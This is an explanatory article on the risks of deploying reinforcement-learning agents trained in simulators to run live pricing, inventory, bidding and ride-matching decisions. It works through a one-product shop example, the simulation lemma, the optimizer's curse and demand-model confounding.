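# Sim-to-real risks when a reinforcement-learning agent trained in a simulator runs a live business

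## How businesses train agents in simulators

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest score. Companies use it for decisions they make thousands of times, such as what to charge, how much stock to order, how much to bid for an advertising slot, and which driver to send to which passenger. Trial and error on paying customers is expensive, so the agent usually practises first on records of past business or in a simulator, a program that imitates the business. It then takes over decisions in the live system, meaning the real business with its customers, suppliers and competitors. An agent trained in a simulator also learns the simulator's mistakes and acts on them in the live system.

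Such agents were at work in all four of these trades by 2026, but Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, judged that field applications outside games, robotics and language models are rare and that few are adequately documented. The most complete case is in inventory. Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026) report in *DeepStock* that by October 2025 their agent handled restocking for every product that the Chinese e-commerce group Alibaba sells on its shopping site Tmall, over a million combinations of product and warehouse. In advertising, Rawat describes two week-long tests at Meta, the owner of Facebook, in which a bidding rule tuned by reinforcement learning improved the company's performance metric by 0.17 and 0.16 percent. At DiDi, a Chinese ride-hailing company, a learned matching system raised drivers' income by 1.3 percent over two weeks in five cities. The record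 is least complete in pricing, where there were field experiments on Tmall from 2018 and a 2015 pilot in five Shanghai hotels. The pilot raised revenue per available room by 11.8 percent, and the chain then adopted the system. The gains at Meta and DiDi are small because the rules already in place were good. Not all of these agents learned in a simulator; the hotels' agent learned from real bookings.

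### States, actions and rewards in one shop

Suppose a shop sells a single product that costs it 10 per unit. It has always charged 20 and sells 60 units a day, so its daily profit is (20 − 10) × 60 = 600. The owner now lets an agent set the price.

*Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field's statistical problems, describes the loop that any such agent goes through. At each decision time the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward, and the environment moves to its next state. For the shop, the decision time is each morning, the action is the price, and the reward (the number the agent is trained to maximise) is the day's profit. The state is whatever is relevant to today's decision, such as the weekday or the stock on the shelf. In this simple shop every day is alike, so the state never changes.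 The policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. Here the policy is a single price, and the owner's old habit of charging 20 is also a policy.

A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and the reward for each step. "Markov" means that once the present state and action are known, earlier history doesn't improve the prediction of the reward and next state. If customers remember last week's price and resent an increase, this condition fails unless the modeller includes last week's price in the state. As Gazi and colleagues point out, a modeller can always meet the condition by treating the entire history as the state, but that state may be too large to use.

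The horizon is the number of decisions whose rewards the agent adds up. If today's price has no effect on tomorrow, as in the bare shop, the horizon is one step and the problem is called a contextual bandit. If the agent also orders stock, the horizon has to be longer, because goods ordered today arrive days later and an oversized order fills the shelf for weeks. For a business with no closing date, the usual method is to multiply a reward k steps ahead by γ to the power k, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. This gives an effective horizon of roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. The Tmall pricing agents used γ = 0.99 with one decision a day, so their effective horizon was about a hundred days.

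*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Production Bidding Policies* (Korenkevych, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) treats each advertising campaign at Meta as one run of a decision process that ends when the budget period does. Each winning bid leaves less money for later bids. The full state of the process includes the condition of every competing campaign. The agent observes almost none of this and works from a short list of facts about its own campaign.

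### Why the agent does not start on customers

An untrained agent doesn't know what any action earns, so it has to take bad actions to learn that they are bad. Korenkevych and colleagues kept under-trained agents off even a small fraction of Meta's traffic, reasoning that a slightly sub-optimal policy can lose millions of dollars within hours. Small experiments also cost money. To collect data on unusual bids, Meta added random noise to its existing rule, with a standard deviation of 5 percent of the bid, and Rawat estimates that this lowered performance by about half a percent over the two weeks of collection. *Learning to Allocate Incentives for Incentivized Advertising via Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The agent there sets the small cash bonus that an app offers a user for watching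 an advertisement, so trying out different bonuses means paying them.

A live market cannot be reset the way a simulator can. Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026), in *Position*, define a simulator as software that implements an environment's dynamics and in which actions have no real consequences. A programmer can therefore run many copies side by side, return any copy to a chosen state, and draw several outcomes from the same state and action. A shop cannot replay a day, and a customer who walked out on Monday over a price of 45 will still remember it on Tuesday.

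Training also takes many attempts, because a poor choice of hyperparameters, the settings chosen before a run starts, can ruin the result. Rawat notes that in the *DeepStock* experiments, one standard algorithm needed 17 configurations before it overtook a rival method, and another needed 32. A failed configuration wastes some computing in a simulator, but in the live system it would leave a warehouse badly stocked for months.

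A few companies have still let agents learn on customers, under tight limits. The hotel chain could not build a demand simulator it trusted, so its agent learned from actual bookings. The agent chose among three levels of average discount. It tried a random level only a tenth of the time, and that level could be no more than one step from the best found so far. The Tmall pricing team, which also had no accurate simulator, first trained its agents on logged decisions by human pricing specialists, a form of offline reinforcement learning.

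### Three kinds of simulator

A parametric simulator is a model of the business written as equations with a limited set of fitted numbers. Xia, Narayanamoorthy and colleagues (2024), in *Simulation-Based Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Personalized Retail Promotions*, built one at the consultancy Bain to train agents that hand out coupons. Each simulated customer decides in turn whether to visit the store, whether to buy in a category, which product to take, and how many. The choice of product follows a formula called the multinomial logit. Each product gets a score that depends on its price and the customer's sensitivity to price. Its chance of being picked is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of the scores of all products in the category. If a category has two products, scoring 1 and 0, the first gets 73 percent of purchases.

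The team had earlier calibrated these equations on public grocery data. It gave random coupons to 100,000 simulated customers for 50 steps, about a year of shopping, and trained several agents on the results. The best agents earned 26 percent more simulated revenue than random coupons did, while offering no coupons earned 12 percent more. For these runs, the team raised the average chance of a store visit to about 90 percent, higher than in the calibrated simulator, and cut the catalogue to 2,514 products.

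A replay simulator plays back recorded history and recomputes only what the agent's actions change. This works well for inventory. *DeepStock* trains an agent on recorded daily demand for each product, and the simulator calculates tomorrow's stock as today's stock minus today's sales, plus whatever arrives. If recorded demand is 60 units and the agent has 50 in stock, it sells 50 and loses 10 sales. With 70 in stock, it would sell 60 and have 10 left. The arithmetic is exact as long as the amount the agent orders doesn't affect how many people want to buy.

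On days when a product sold out, the records show sales but not demand, so Alibaba estimates demand from the hour at which stock ran out. The simulator also assumes a fixed delivery time. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that a policy based on this assumption may hold too little stock if real delivery times vary widely, but in their experience a simple model that allows better training is more useful than a faithful one.

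Replay also works for auctions if the log contains the competing bids, because the program can recompute who would have won at any other bid. Rawat reports that an Alibaba search advertising system processed 200 billion replayed auctions in about two hours. For ride matching, *ProfiLLM* (2026) describes a DiDi simulator that replays five full days of orders and driver availability in each city and runs the same matching procedure as the production system. Unmatched orders return to the queue for up to 180 seconds. *GenMatch* (2026), another DiDi matching system, was run in similar simulators before a 14-day test in live traffic.

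The shop cannot set its price by replaying past days, because it charged 20 on every recorded day and has no data on sales at 30.

The remaining kind is the learned simulator, in which a neural network replaces both the equations and the recorded data. The best-known early example is *Virtual-Taobao* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2018), a virtual copy of Alibaba's marketplace Taobao built from hundreds of millions of customer records. One network generates artificial customers and their search requests, while a second tries to tell them from real ones, which trains the first to make them more realistic. Another pair of networks, trained in a similar way, models whether these customers buy, turn the page or leave when shown a page of results. A search policy trained on the simulated customers brought in over 2 percent more revenue on the real Taobao than conventional supervised methods did.

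ByteDance's simulator for bonuses has separate parts that predict, for a given user and bonus, the chance that the user accepts the offer, the chance that a user who accepts watches to the end, and the advertising revenue. The platform earns the revenue when the user accepts but pays the bonus only if the user finishes. If half of users accept, 80 percent of those finish, the revenue is 12 cents and the bonus is 5 cents, the expected profit per offer is 0.5 × 12 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 5 = 4 cents. Another network predicts how the user's recent behaviour will change, which affects the response to the next offer.

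Zhao and colleagues mixed such simulated responses with real records and tested the resulting policy on live users. Net profit per user rose by 7.96 percent over an earlier policy. Switching back to the same learning algorithm without the simulator cut it by 6.56 percent. This is good evidence that the simulator helped, although the version with the simulator also penalized over-optimistic estimates, and the test does not separate the two effects. Learned simulators have errors that are hard to locate. *AuctionNet* (2024), an advertising simulator that generates its auctions with deep networks trained on a real platform, comes with a warning that the generated data resemble the real data in general but are biased in some details.

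### The shop's simulator and its answer

The shop's owner chooses a parametric simulator with one equation:

sales per day = 100 − 2 × price

At a price of 20, the sales formula 100 − 2 × price gives 60 units, which matches the shop's books. Daily profit is the margin times the sales, or (price − 10) × (100 − 2 × price).

| Price | Simulated sales | Simulated profit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | 0 |
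| 20 | 60 | 600 |
| 25 | 50 | 750 |
| 30 | 40 | 800 |
| 35 | 30 | 750 |
| 40 | 20 | 600 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 |

The agent sees only the profit for each price it tries, not the equation. A simple agent keeps an estimate for every price, starting at 0, and after each trial moves that price's estimate a tenth of the way towards the profit it just received. At a price of 30, the estimate rises from 0 to 80, then 152, then 216.8, and reaches 796 after 50 trials. Once the agent has tried every whole-number price from 10 to 50 fifty times, the estimate for 30 is the highest. With a longer horizon, the agent would add to each profit the discounted estimate for the best action in the next state, as in Q-learning.

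The profit formula rearranges to 800 − 2 × (price − 30)², which confirms that profit is largest when the price is 30. "Charge 30" is therefore the simulator-optimal policy, the one that earns the most in the simulator. Its simulated profit is 800 a day, 200 more than the shop has ever made.

### Solving a simulator and using it as a stand-in

Vandergrift and colleagues criticize researchers for confusing two ways to grade an agent's training in a simulator. In the first, the goal is to solve the simulator, as when an engineer looks for the best controller for a simulated water-treatment plant. The agent may then use parallel copies of the simulator and reset them, and only the best policy found at the end counts. In the second, the simulator is a proxy used to learn how an algorithm would perform if it had to learn in the real world. The algorithm should then have a single copy and no resets,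 and every reward it collects while learning counts.

On the first test, the shop's agent scores a perfect 800. On the second it does badly, because trying 41 prices fifty times each takes 2,050 days, more than five and a half years of trading. By the simulator's equation, the average profit over those days is 520, less than the 600 the shop earned before. A more efficient agent would waste fewer days, but its two scores would still differ. Vandergrift and colleagues show the same problem with an algorithm that looks fast when it plays 128 copies of a small video game at once but is much slower with one copy.

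Businesses train an agent to solve the simulator, then use the resulting policy in the live system. Engineers call this practice sim-to-real, and Vandergrift and colleagues treat it as a separate use of simulators. Solving the simulator is a legitimate step, but a policy that does better there may not do better for the business. Shi and colleagues found that a powerful algorithm could easily do well in Virtual Taobao and poorly on the real site. The same problem can arise when a business uses a simulator to choose between finished policies. *Scalable Dynamic Pricing of Substitutable Products through Structure-Guided Policy Learning* (2026) uses a logit model fitted to past sales both to generate the training data and to pick the final policy, and it notes that this policy may not be the best one in the market where it is finally tested.

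The 800 follows with certainty from the equation, but the shop can count on earning it only if customers behave as the equation predicts at a price none of them has ever paid.

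## The gap between simulated and live performance

Suppose the shop's real customers are more sensitive to price than the simulator's equation assumes, and buy 120 − 3 × price units a day. At the old price of 20, both formulas give 60 units, so the owner could not have used past sales to distinguish them. At a price of 30, the live shop sells 30 units where the simulator predicted 40. Daily profit is 600, the same as before the shop had an agent, instead of the predicted 800.

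The sim-to-real gap of a policy is its performance in the simulator minus its performance in the live system. Da, Turnau and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL*, write it as

G(π) = ψ_s(π) − ψ_r(π)

where π is the policy, ψ is any measure of performance, such as average daily profit, and the subscripts s and r stand for the simulator and the real world. The measure has to be the same on both sides. If the simulator counts profit before refunds and the accountants count it after refunds, a gap appears even when every customer behaves as predicted. For "charge 30" the gap is 200 a day, and for "charge 20" it is zero. Each policy has its own gap, so a simulator that reproduces the old policy's results perfectly may still be far off for a new one.

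### Prediction error and lost profit

| Price | Simulated profit | Live profit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 600 | 600 | 0 |
| 25 | 750 | 675 | 75 |
| 30 | 800 | 600 | 200 |
| 35 | 750 | 375 | 375 |

The best price in the live shop is 25, which earns 675 a day, so the shop loses 75 a day by charging 30. This loss is different from the gap of 200, which is the error in predicting what one fixed policy earns and hurts an owner who has budgeted for 800. The 75 is the loss from deploying the simulator-optimal policy instead of the truly best one, and it is the most the shop could gain from a better simulator. Researchers call this kind of loss regret. *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, defines it as the loss relative to the best fixed policy over the whole period in which the system runs.

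The gap between simulated and live profit does not measure how much the shop loses by charging the wrong price. If the simulator had the right demand but left out 150 a day in fixed costs, every policy would have a gap of 150, but the best price in the simulator would still be the best price in the shop. Suppose instead that demand follows the simulator's equation exactly, except that at a price of 45 people start to buy the product as a gift and 30 units sell instead of 10. The gap at 30 is zero, but a price of 45 would earn 35 × 30 = 1,050 a day, which is 250 more. The owner would not discover this loss by comparing forecast and actual profit at 30, because the two would match.

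Lobel and Parr (2024) show in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* that the loss is still at most the sum of the prediction errors for the truly best policy and the simulator-optimal one. The simulator-optimal policy has the higher simulated score by definition, so the other policy can perform better in the live system only if at least one of the two simulated scores is wrong. In the shop, the two errors are 75 and 200, so the loss could have been as much as 275, but it is 75. If the prediction error for every policy is within some limit, the loss is at most twice that limit.

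### Observation, action, transition and reward gaps

Da and colleagues trace the gap to four parts of the Markov decision process, and *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same four.

An observation gap arises when the agent sees something different in the live system from what it saw in training. Simulators often give the agent the complete state, while live data are partial, noisy or late. Parikh and colleagues give the example of a store that sells out, where the retailer knows how many units it sold but not whether it could have sold more. If demand is 80 units and the store stocks 60, the simulator shows the agent 80 but the live record shows 60. Liu and colleagues cite a measured case from a related field, in which language models fill in parameters for other software. When users wrote in Chinese instead of English, the error rate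 of OpenAI's GPT-5 rose from 13.5 to 28.5 percent. In such cases the model often interprets the request correctly but copies the user's Chinese words into a field that accepts only English.

An action gap occurs when the agent's decision does not take effect as it did in the simulator. The usual causes are coarser options than the simulator allowed and delays. For example, an agent may order 37 units from a supplier that ships only cases of 24, or lower a price at midnight when staff won't update the shelf label until noon.

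A transition gap means that the same state and action lead to a different next state in the live business than in the simulator. Alibaba's inventory simulator assumes a fixed delivery time, so this gap appears whenever a real truck is late. For example, a shelf could be full on Thursday in the simulator but empty in reality.

A reward gap is a difference between the number the agent maximises and what the business wants. For example, if the simulator ignores returns when it calculates the profit from a coupon, the agent will send coupons to customers who return everything they buy.

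The four parts can overlap, so they do not add up neatly to G(π) and work better as a checklist. For example, a late price change is an action gap, but it also changes that day's profit and the next day's stock.

In *Sim2Signal*, Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) measured the four kinds of error separately in traffic-light control. They trained each controller in one simulator and tested it in a second, which stood in for the real road. This let them introduce one kind of error at a time, in 33 settings on ten road networks. All four kinds made the controllers perform worse. Delay did the most damage, with the signal changing 20 to 60 seconds after the controller's request. The harm also varied widely within each kind. Among observation errors, for example, a shortened detection zone did the most harm and failed sensors the least. The measurements are clean because both environments were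 simulated, but nobody has shown that the ranking holds for a shop that makes decisions once a day.

The same experiment showed a limit of the subtraction formula. The "real" objective included carbon dioxide emissions and near-collisions, which the training simulator could not compute, so there was no simulated score to subtract from. Rafi and colleagues instead reported regret against a policy trained directly on the true objective. A business that cares about customer goodwill has the same problem if its simulator does not measure goodwill.

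### The simulation lemma

For a one-step decision, such as the shop's price, the gap is the error in that day's simulated profit. Over longer horizons, an error in predicting tomorrow's state also carries into the predictions for every later day. The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh proved in 2002, puts an upper bound on the resulting gap.

Scale the rewards so that each lies between 0 and 1, and let γ be the discount factor. The simulator and the live system have the same states and actions. Two numbers describe the simulator's errors:

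- ε_R is the largest error in the expected reward, over all states and actions.
- ε_T is the largest error in the probabilities of the next state, again over all states and actions. The error for one state and action is the sum of the absolute differences over all possible next states.

If the simulator gives a 30 percent chance of an empty shelf tomorrow and the true chance is 30.5 percent, the differences are 0.005 for "empty" and 0.005 for "not empty", and the error is 0.01. In the form that Lobel and Parr give, the lemma holds for every policy and every starting state:

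|simulated value − live value| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ ε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

The value of a state is the discounted sum of rewards from there on, which can be at most 1/(1 − γ).

The proof is short. Call the largest value error over all states E. The value of a state is today's reward plus γ times the value of tomorrow's state. Today's reward can be wrong by at most ε_R. The probabilities for tomorrow can also be wrong, but then at most ε_T/2 of the probability sits on the wrong states. No two states differ in value by more than 1/(1 − γ), so this mistake costs at most γ ε_T / (2(1 − γ)). Finally, the value assigned to tomorrow's state can itself be wrong by up to E, which counts as γE today. Adding these up gives

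E ≤ ε_R + γ ε_T / (2(1 − γ)) + γE

Moving γE to the left and dividing by 1 − γ gives the lemma.

The Tmall pricing agents used γ = 0.99, at which a policy can earn at most 100. If the simulator's rewards are perfect and ε_T = 0.01, meaning that half a percentage point of probability is misplaced, the limit on the forecast error is 0.99 × 0.01 / (2 × 0.0001) = 49.5, or about half of the maximum earnings. A reward error of 0.01 would add only 0.01/0.01 = 1 to that limit. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that the damage from transition errors grows with the square of the effective horizon, while reward errors are much less severe.

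The classic bound exaggerates, however. Its proof lets the simulator misplace a fresh 0.5 percent of the total probability at every step, and after enough steps that comes to more than all of it. Lobel and Parr instead track how much probability the simulated and live systems still share. After one step they share at least 99.5 percent, and each later step keeps at least 99.5 percent of what was left, so after a hundred steps they still share at least 61 percent. This gives a lower limit, which is exact in the sense that some pair of systems reaches it:

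| γ | Effective horizon | Most a policy can earn | Classic limit on the error | Exact limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 100 | 49.5 | 33.1 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,995 | 833 |

*(Perfect rewards and a transition error of 0.01 throughout.)*

The classic limit in the bottom row is five times the most that any policy can earn, so it rules out nothing. The pair of systems that reaches the exact limit is simple and could represent a customer worth 1 a day. The simulator treats the customer as permanent, which makes the value 100. In the live system, the customer has a 0.5 percent chance each day of leaving for good, which lowers the value to 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.995) = 66.9. An error that small is easy to miss in the data, but it removes a third of the value because the customer never returns.

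### What a business can do with the bound

The lemma helps in deciding where to trust a simulator. The worst-case gap is about 4 percent of the maximum with an effective horizon of ten steps, and a third with a horizon of a hundred. Luo and colleagues give this growth as the reason some researchers run a learned simulator for fewer than ten steps at a time. The lemma also suggests correcting errors about lasting effects, such as customers leaving, before refining the estimate of today's margin.

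The 33.1 is nearly useless as a forecast because it assumes the worst possible arrangement of the errors, which most businesses won't have. Doubling it, as the earlier argument allows, guarantees only that the simulator-optimal policy loses no more than about 66 of the 100 available, which is too weak to justify a launch.

Worse, no business knows its ε_T, because it is a maximum over every state and action, including actions nobody has tried. The shop, for example, has sales data for only one price. Luo and colleagues present a second version of the lemma that replaces the maximum with the average error on the recorded data, which can be measured, plus a term for how far the new policy departs from the one that produced the records. That term uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With γ = 0.99 and a divergence of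 only 0.01, the term is about 2,800 on a scale whose maximum is 100. For a shop that always charged 20 and now charges 30, the divergence is infinite. Trust in the simulator should fall as the policy moves away from past practice, and the second version reflects this, but its numbers are too large to use for setting a budget.

The lemma also assumes that the simulator has the same states as the live system. If customers remember last week's price but the simulator has no variable for it, there is no correct ε_T. Parikh and colleagues prove a related bound for systems with a hidden variable, where the true response to an action depends on which policies the business has already run.

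### Why the chosen policy disappoints

The lemma limits the size of the gap but does not determine its sign. If the simulator's errors average out to zero, a policy picked without looking at its score would do better live than in simulation as often as it did worse. But the agent picks the policy with the highest score, which may be high because the policy is good or because simulator errors inflated it, so the chosen policy tends to do worse live than in simulation.

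Suppose ten pricing policies would each earn 700 a day in the live system, and the simulator scores each with an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 50. The highest of ten such errors averages 1.54 standard deviations, so the highest-scoring policy will score about 777 on average. The business launches it, earns 700, and looks for a problem in the market, though there is none. The average excess is 0.85 standard deviations with three candidates, 2.5 with a hundred, and 3.2 with a thousand. A learning agent may search through far more policies than that, although their errors are not independent. In the shop, for example, one wrong demand slope inflates the scores of prices 29, 30 and 31 together.

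*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect in decision analysis. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) lists other names for it, including "winner's curse" and "post-decision surprise". The disappointment shrinks as the options' true values get further apart. *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced some faulty figures, but this pattern held. With two equally good options, the chosen option's estimate exceeds its true value by 0.56 standard deviations on average. With two options three standard deviations apart, the average excess is 0.06. The curse is therefore mild when one policy is clearly best and strongest late in tuning, when the remaining candidates are nearly equal.

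Choosing a policy on one half of the records and scoring it on the other corrects for random noise, but *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that this fails when the model itself is biased. In one of the paper's examples, an action lies on a scale from 0 to 1, and its payoff climbs steadily to 1 at 0.99 and then collapses to 0 at the end of the scale. An analyst with unlimited data on randomly chosen actions fits a straight line through the origin. The fit is excellent, with a typical error of about 0.06, because the region where the payoff collapses is so small. But the line keeps rising, so the optimiser picks the action 1, where the predicted payoff is 0.995 and the actual payoff is 0. The second half of the data would produce the same line and the same prediction.

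Bastani and colleagues found 55 papers from ten years of *Management Science*, a leading journal, that fitted a model to data, optimised a decision with it and reported the improvement. All but two measured the improvement with a model, and 35 of those 53 used the same model that had produced the policy. Twenty-four of the 53 were about revenue management, the field that includes pricing. Only nine gave a confidence interval, and none of the intervals accounted for an optimiser having chosen the policy.

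To see how large the false gains could be, Bastani and colleagues built an artificial version of the problem of assigning refugees to 43 American locations so that as many as possible find work. They set the job chances so that no assignment could beat a random one. The standard method still reported gains of about 60 percent, within the range of 22 to 75 percent in published studies of real refugees. A model can therefore report a 60 percent gain when there is none. The published gains may still be real. After Bastani and colleagues shared their critique, the team behind one of those studies established gains with estimates that do not rely on a model.

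The same thing happens when a company has a fixed number of equal coupons and gives them to the customers with the highest predicted response. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation* (2026) finds that the customers chosen are disproportionately those with scores inflated by noise. Even an estimator that corrects the model with observed outcomes overstated the policy's value when the policy and the estimate came from the same data.

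### Simulation optimisation bias

Roboticists have a version of the curse that a team can estimate before launch. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, consider an engineer who doesn't know a robot's exact masses and friction, and so trains a policy on n simulators with randomly drawn values (domain randomisation). They define the simulation optimisation bias as

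b = E[max over π of Ĵ_n(π)] − max over π of E[J(π)]

Here Ĵ_n(π) is the policy's average score on the n sampled simulators, J(π) is its score on a randomly drawn one, and E is the average over random draws. The formula gives the difference between the best score on a sample and the best expected score across the whole range of simulators. This difference is never negative, because a policy chosen after seeing the sample can exploit its quirks.

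Suppose the shop's owner knows that sales are 60 at a price of 20, and that each unit increase in price reduces sales by either 2 or 3, with equal probability. An agent trained on one randomly drawn simulator finds a best profit of either 800 or 675, which averages 737.5. An owner who doesn't know the slope does best by charging 27, for an expected profit of 722.5. The bias is the difference, 15 a day.

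The disappointment is larger than the bias. An agent trained on the first slope charges 30 and one trained on the second charges 25, and across both possible markets these prices earn 706.25 on average. The owner expects 737.5, so the disappointment is 31.25. Of this, 15 is the bias. The other 16.25 is what Muratore and colleagues call the optimality gap, the loss from using this policy instead of the best one for the whole range. The disappointment therefore includes both quantities from the start of this discussion, an error in the forecast and a loss from the wrong choice.

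For a real robot nobody can calculate these averages exactly, so Muratore and colleagues estimate them:

1. Train a candidate policy on a set of random simulators.
2. Draw several fresh sets and, starting from the candidate, train a reference policy on each.
3. Run the candidate and each reference on that reference's own simulators, with identical starting conditions, and record how much better the reference does.
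4. Calculate an upper confidence limit on the average difference. If it is below a chosen threshold, stop. Otherwise repeat with more simulators.

The reference policies are tested in the simulated conditions they were optimised for, so on average the measured difference exceeds the candidate's true optimality gap by exactly the simulation optimisation bias, which would be 31.25 in the shop. This makes the estimate cautious, and the bias shrinks as n grows. The method takes a lot of computing time because most of the simulated experience goes into training reference policies that nobody will deploy.

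The bias caused failures on two laboratory devices, one that keeps a ball centred on a tilting plate and one that balances a pole on a moving cart. Policies trained on a single simulator, set to the manufacturer's values, solved both tasks in simulation. On the hardware, they failed all but two of the ball trials and every pole trial, while most policies trained on varied simulators worked.

The main weakness, according to Muratore and colleagues, is that the live system has to lie within the range of simulators sampled, which no one can guarantee. If each extra unit of price really reduces the shop's sales by 5 units, a price of 30 sells 10 units and earns 200 a day. Training on simulators with slopes between 2 and 3 would not have revealed this, however many were sampled.

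## Model mismatch: wrong parameters and missing mechanisms

Suppose the shop's customers are even more sensitive to price and buy 140 − 4 × price units a day. This formula also matches the shop's books, since it gives 60 units at the old price of 20. At the simulator's optimal price of 30, the shop sells 20 units and earns 20 × 20 = 400 a day, compared with the 800 the simulator predicted and the 600 the shop earned before it had an agent.

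The best price is 22.5, at which the shop sells 50 units and earns 625 a day. Charging 30 therefore earns 225 a day less than the best price and 200 less than the old one. A perfect simulator would have raised profit by only 25 a day, much less than the 200 lost by charging 30.

Any line of the form 60 − slope × (price − 20) passes through the one point in the shop's records. The slope alone decides what the shop should charge:

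| Real slope | Best price | Profit at best price | Profit at 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 800 | 800 |
| 3 | 25 | 675 | 600 |
| 4 | 22.5 | 625 | 400 |
| 6 | 20 | 600 | 0 |

The simulator has a demand slope of 2, but the real slope is 4. If the two were reversed, the agent would charge 22.5 and the shop would earn 687.5, which is 112.5 below the best possible profit but still above the old 600. Underestimating customers' sensitivity to price is therefore the more dangerous error here.

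### Numbers, equations and drift

Model mismatch is an error already present in the simulator at launch. In the shop's case, one number is wrong. Demand does fall in a straight line as the price rises, and the simulator would have been exactly right with a slope of 4. A simulator can also have the wrong equation, or no equation for something that matters, and then no choice of numbers will make it right.

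Suppose customers do follow 100 − 2 × price, but a competitor across the street sells the same product at 25, and half the customers go there when the shop's price is above 25. At 30 the shop sells 20 units instead of 40 and earns 400. This is the same result as with the wrong slope, though every number in the simulator is correct. The best price is now 25, which earns 750.

Drift can also reduce profit to the same 400 a day. If the rival opens six months after launch, the simulator is right on the first day and the shop earns 800 a day for those six months, then 400.

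The three cases call for different precautions. Suppose the owner tries a price of 22 for a few weeks before launch. If the slope is 4, sales settle at about 52 a day instead of the 56 that the simulator predicts, and the owner can correct the number. If the rival is already across the street, sales settle at 56, because the missing mechanism has no effect below 25. The result matches the simulator's prediction and makes the owner more confident about charging 30. If the rival has yet to open, no test before launch can measure its effect.

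Whether an error is a wrong parameter or a missing mechanism depends on how the modeller writes the simulator. Once the simulator includes a term for the rival's price, the missing mechanism becomes one more parameter to fit. Building more structure into a policy can also make it perform worse when the assumptions behind that structure are wrong. *Scalable Dynamic Pricing of Substitutable Products through Structure-Guided Policy Learning* compares two policies for pricing several flights on one route. Both use the logit formula for customers' choices, but one also sets each fare to the value of keeping the seat for a later sale plus a markup common to all flights, which is optimal only if the formula is true. That policy did better when the simulated customers followed the formula, but the policy that learned fares directly did better when the customers were a mixture of groups with different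 tastes.

A single logit formula mispredicts what a mix of customers will choose because it assumes that people who give up one flight switch to the other options in proportion to each option's popularity. Commuters who give up the 7:00 flight mostly want the 8:00, however popular the noon flight is with tourists.

### Prices that hardly varied

A shop that has always charged 20 has no information about the slope of its demand curve. Most companies have some, but it may be very little. In the Midwestern supermarket chain studied in *Observational Price Variation in Scanner Data Cannot Reproduce Experimental Price Elasticities* (Bray, Sanders and Stamatopoulos, 2024), the typical product in a store kept the same base price (the regular price without temporary discounts) for all 14 months before the researchers' experiment.

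Small price changes improve the estimate of the demand slope only slowly. Suppose the shop charged 19 for eight days and 21 for another eight, and that chance alone gives daily sales a standard deviation of 8, roughly what 60 independent purchases a day would produce. The estimated slope is the difference between the two averages divided by 2, and its standard error is also 2. An estimate of 4 is compatible with any slope from about 0 to 8. A slope of 8 would make 18.75 the best price, and a slope near 0 would justify almost any price, however high.

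Testing prices of 15 and 25 for eight days each would cut the standard error to 0.4. Reaching the same precision with prices of 19 and 21 would take 200 days at each price. Larger price changes save time but not money, because both tests earn 1,600 less in total than the old price would. The narrow test earns an average of 596 a day, 4 less than the old price, for 400 days. The wide test earns an average of 500 a day, 100 less than the old price, for 16 days.

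A more complex model doesn't solve the problem. *Machine Learning based Framework for Robust Price-Sensitivity Estimation* (2022), a study of airline pricing, points out that a complex model fitted directly to demand generally cannot make reasonable predictions for prices outside the range in its training data.

### Prices that followed demand

Suppose the owner had instead charged 25 in busy weeks, when customers buy 10 more units a day at any price, and 20 in other weeks. Demand in busy weeks is 150 − 4 × price, so the books show 60 units a day at 20 and 50 at 25. The line through these two points is the simulator's equation, 100 − 2 × price. It fits the records perfectly, but its slope is half the real one because the extra demand in busy weeks offset 10 of the 20 units a day lost to the higher price.

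Statisticians call this confounding. Something that affects sales also affected the price, and the records mix the two effects. If busy weeks added 30 units instead of 10, the books would show 70 units at a price of 25, and sales would appear to rise with price. An agent trained on such a demand line would charge the highest price it could. Ai, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2026), in *From Confounding to Learning*, warn that when platforms such as ticket and food-delivery sites regress quantities on prices, they can get a positive slope in this way.

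The error reverses if the owner instead cuts the price to 18 in peak weeks, when customers buy 20 more units at any price. Sales in those weeks are 160 − 72 = 88, so the fitted slope is 28/2 = 14 and the best price in the simulator is about 17. At that price, the shop would earn around 500 a day in an ordinary week.

The natural correction is to compare busy weeks only with other busy weeks, and ordinary weeks with ordinary ones. This doesn't help the owner in the first example, because every busy week had a price of 25 and every ordinary week a price of 20. The airline framework has the same limit. It uses neural networks to predict the usual price and demand from known features of a booking, then estimates sensitivity from the deviations. This requires some deviations, and they must not come from a demand factor that the features leave out. The data usually can't show whether such a factor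 exists. *The Power and Limits of Predictive Approaches to Observational-Data-Driven Optimization* (2016) notes that the size of the confounding error is generally unknown and can't be estimated from the records. The paper does bound the resulting loss of profit, but only under added assumptions. It gives the common retail practice of advertising and discounting at the same time as an example of helpful structure, but the owner who raised prices in busy weeks did not follow that practice.

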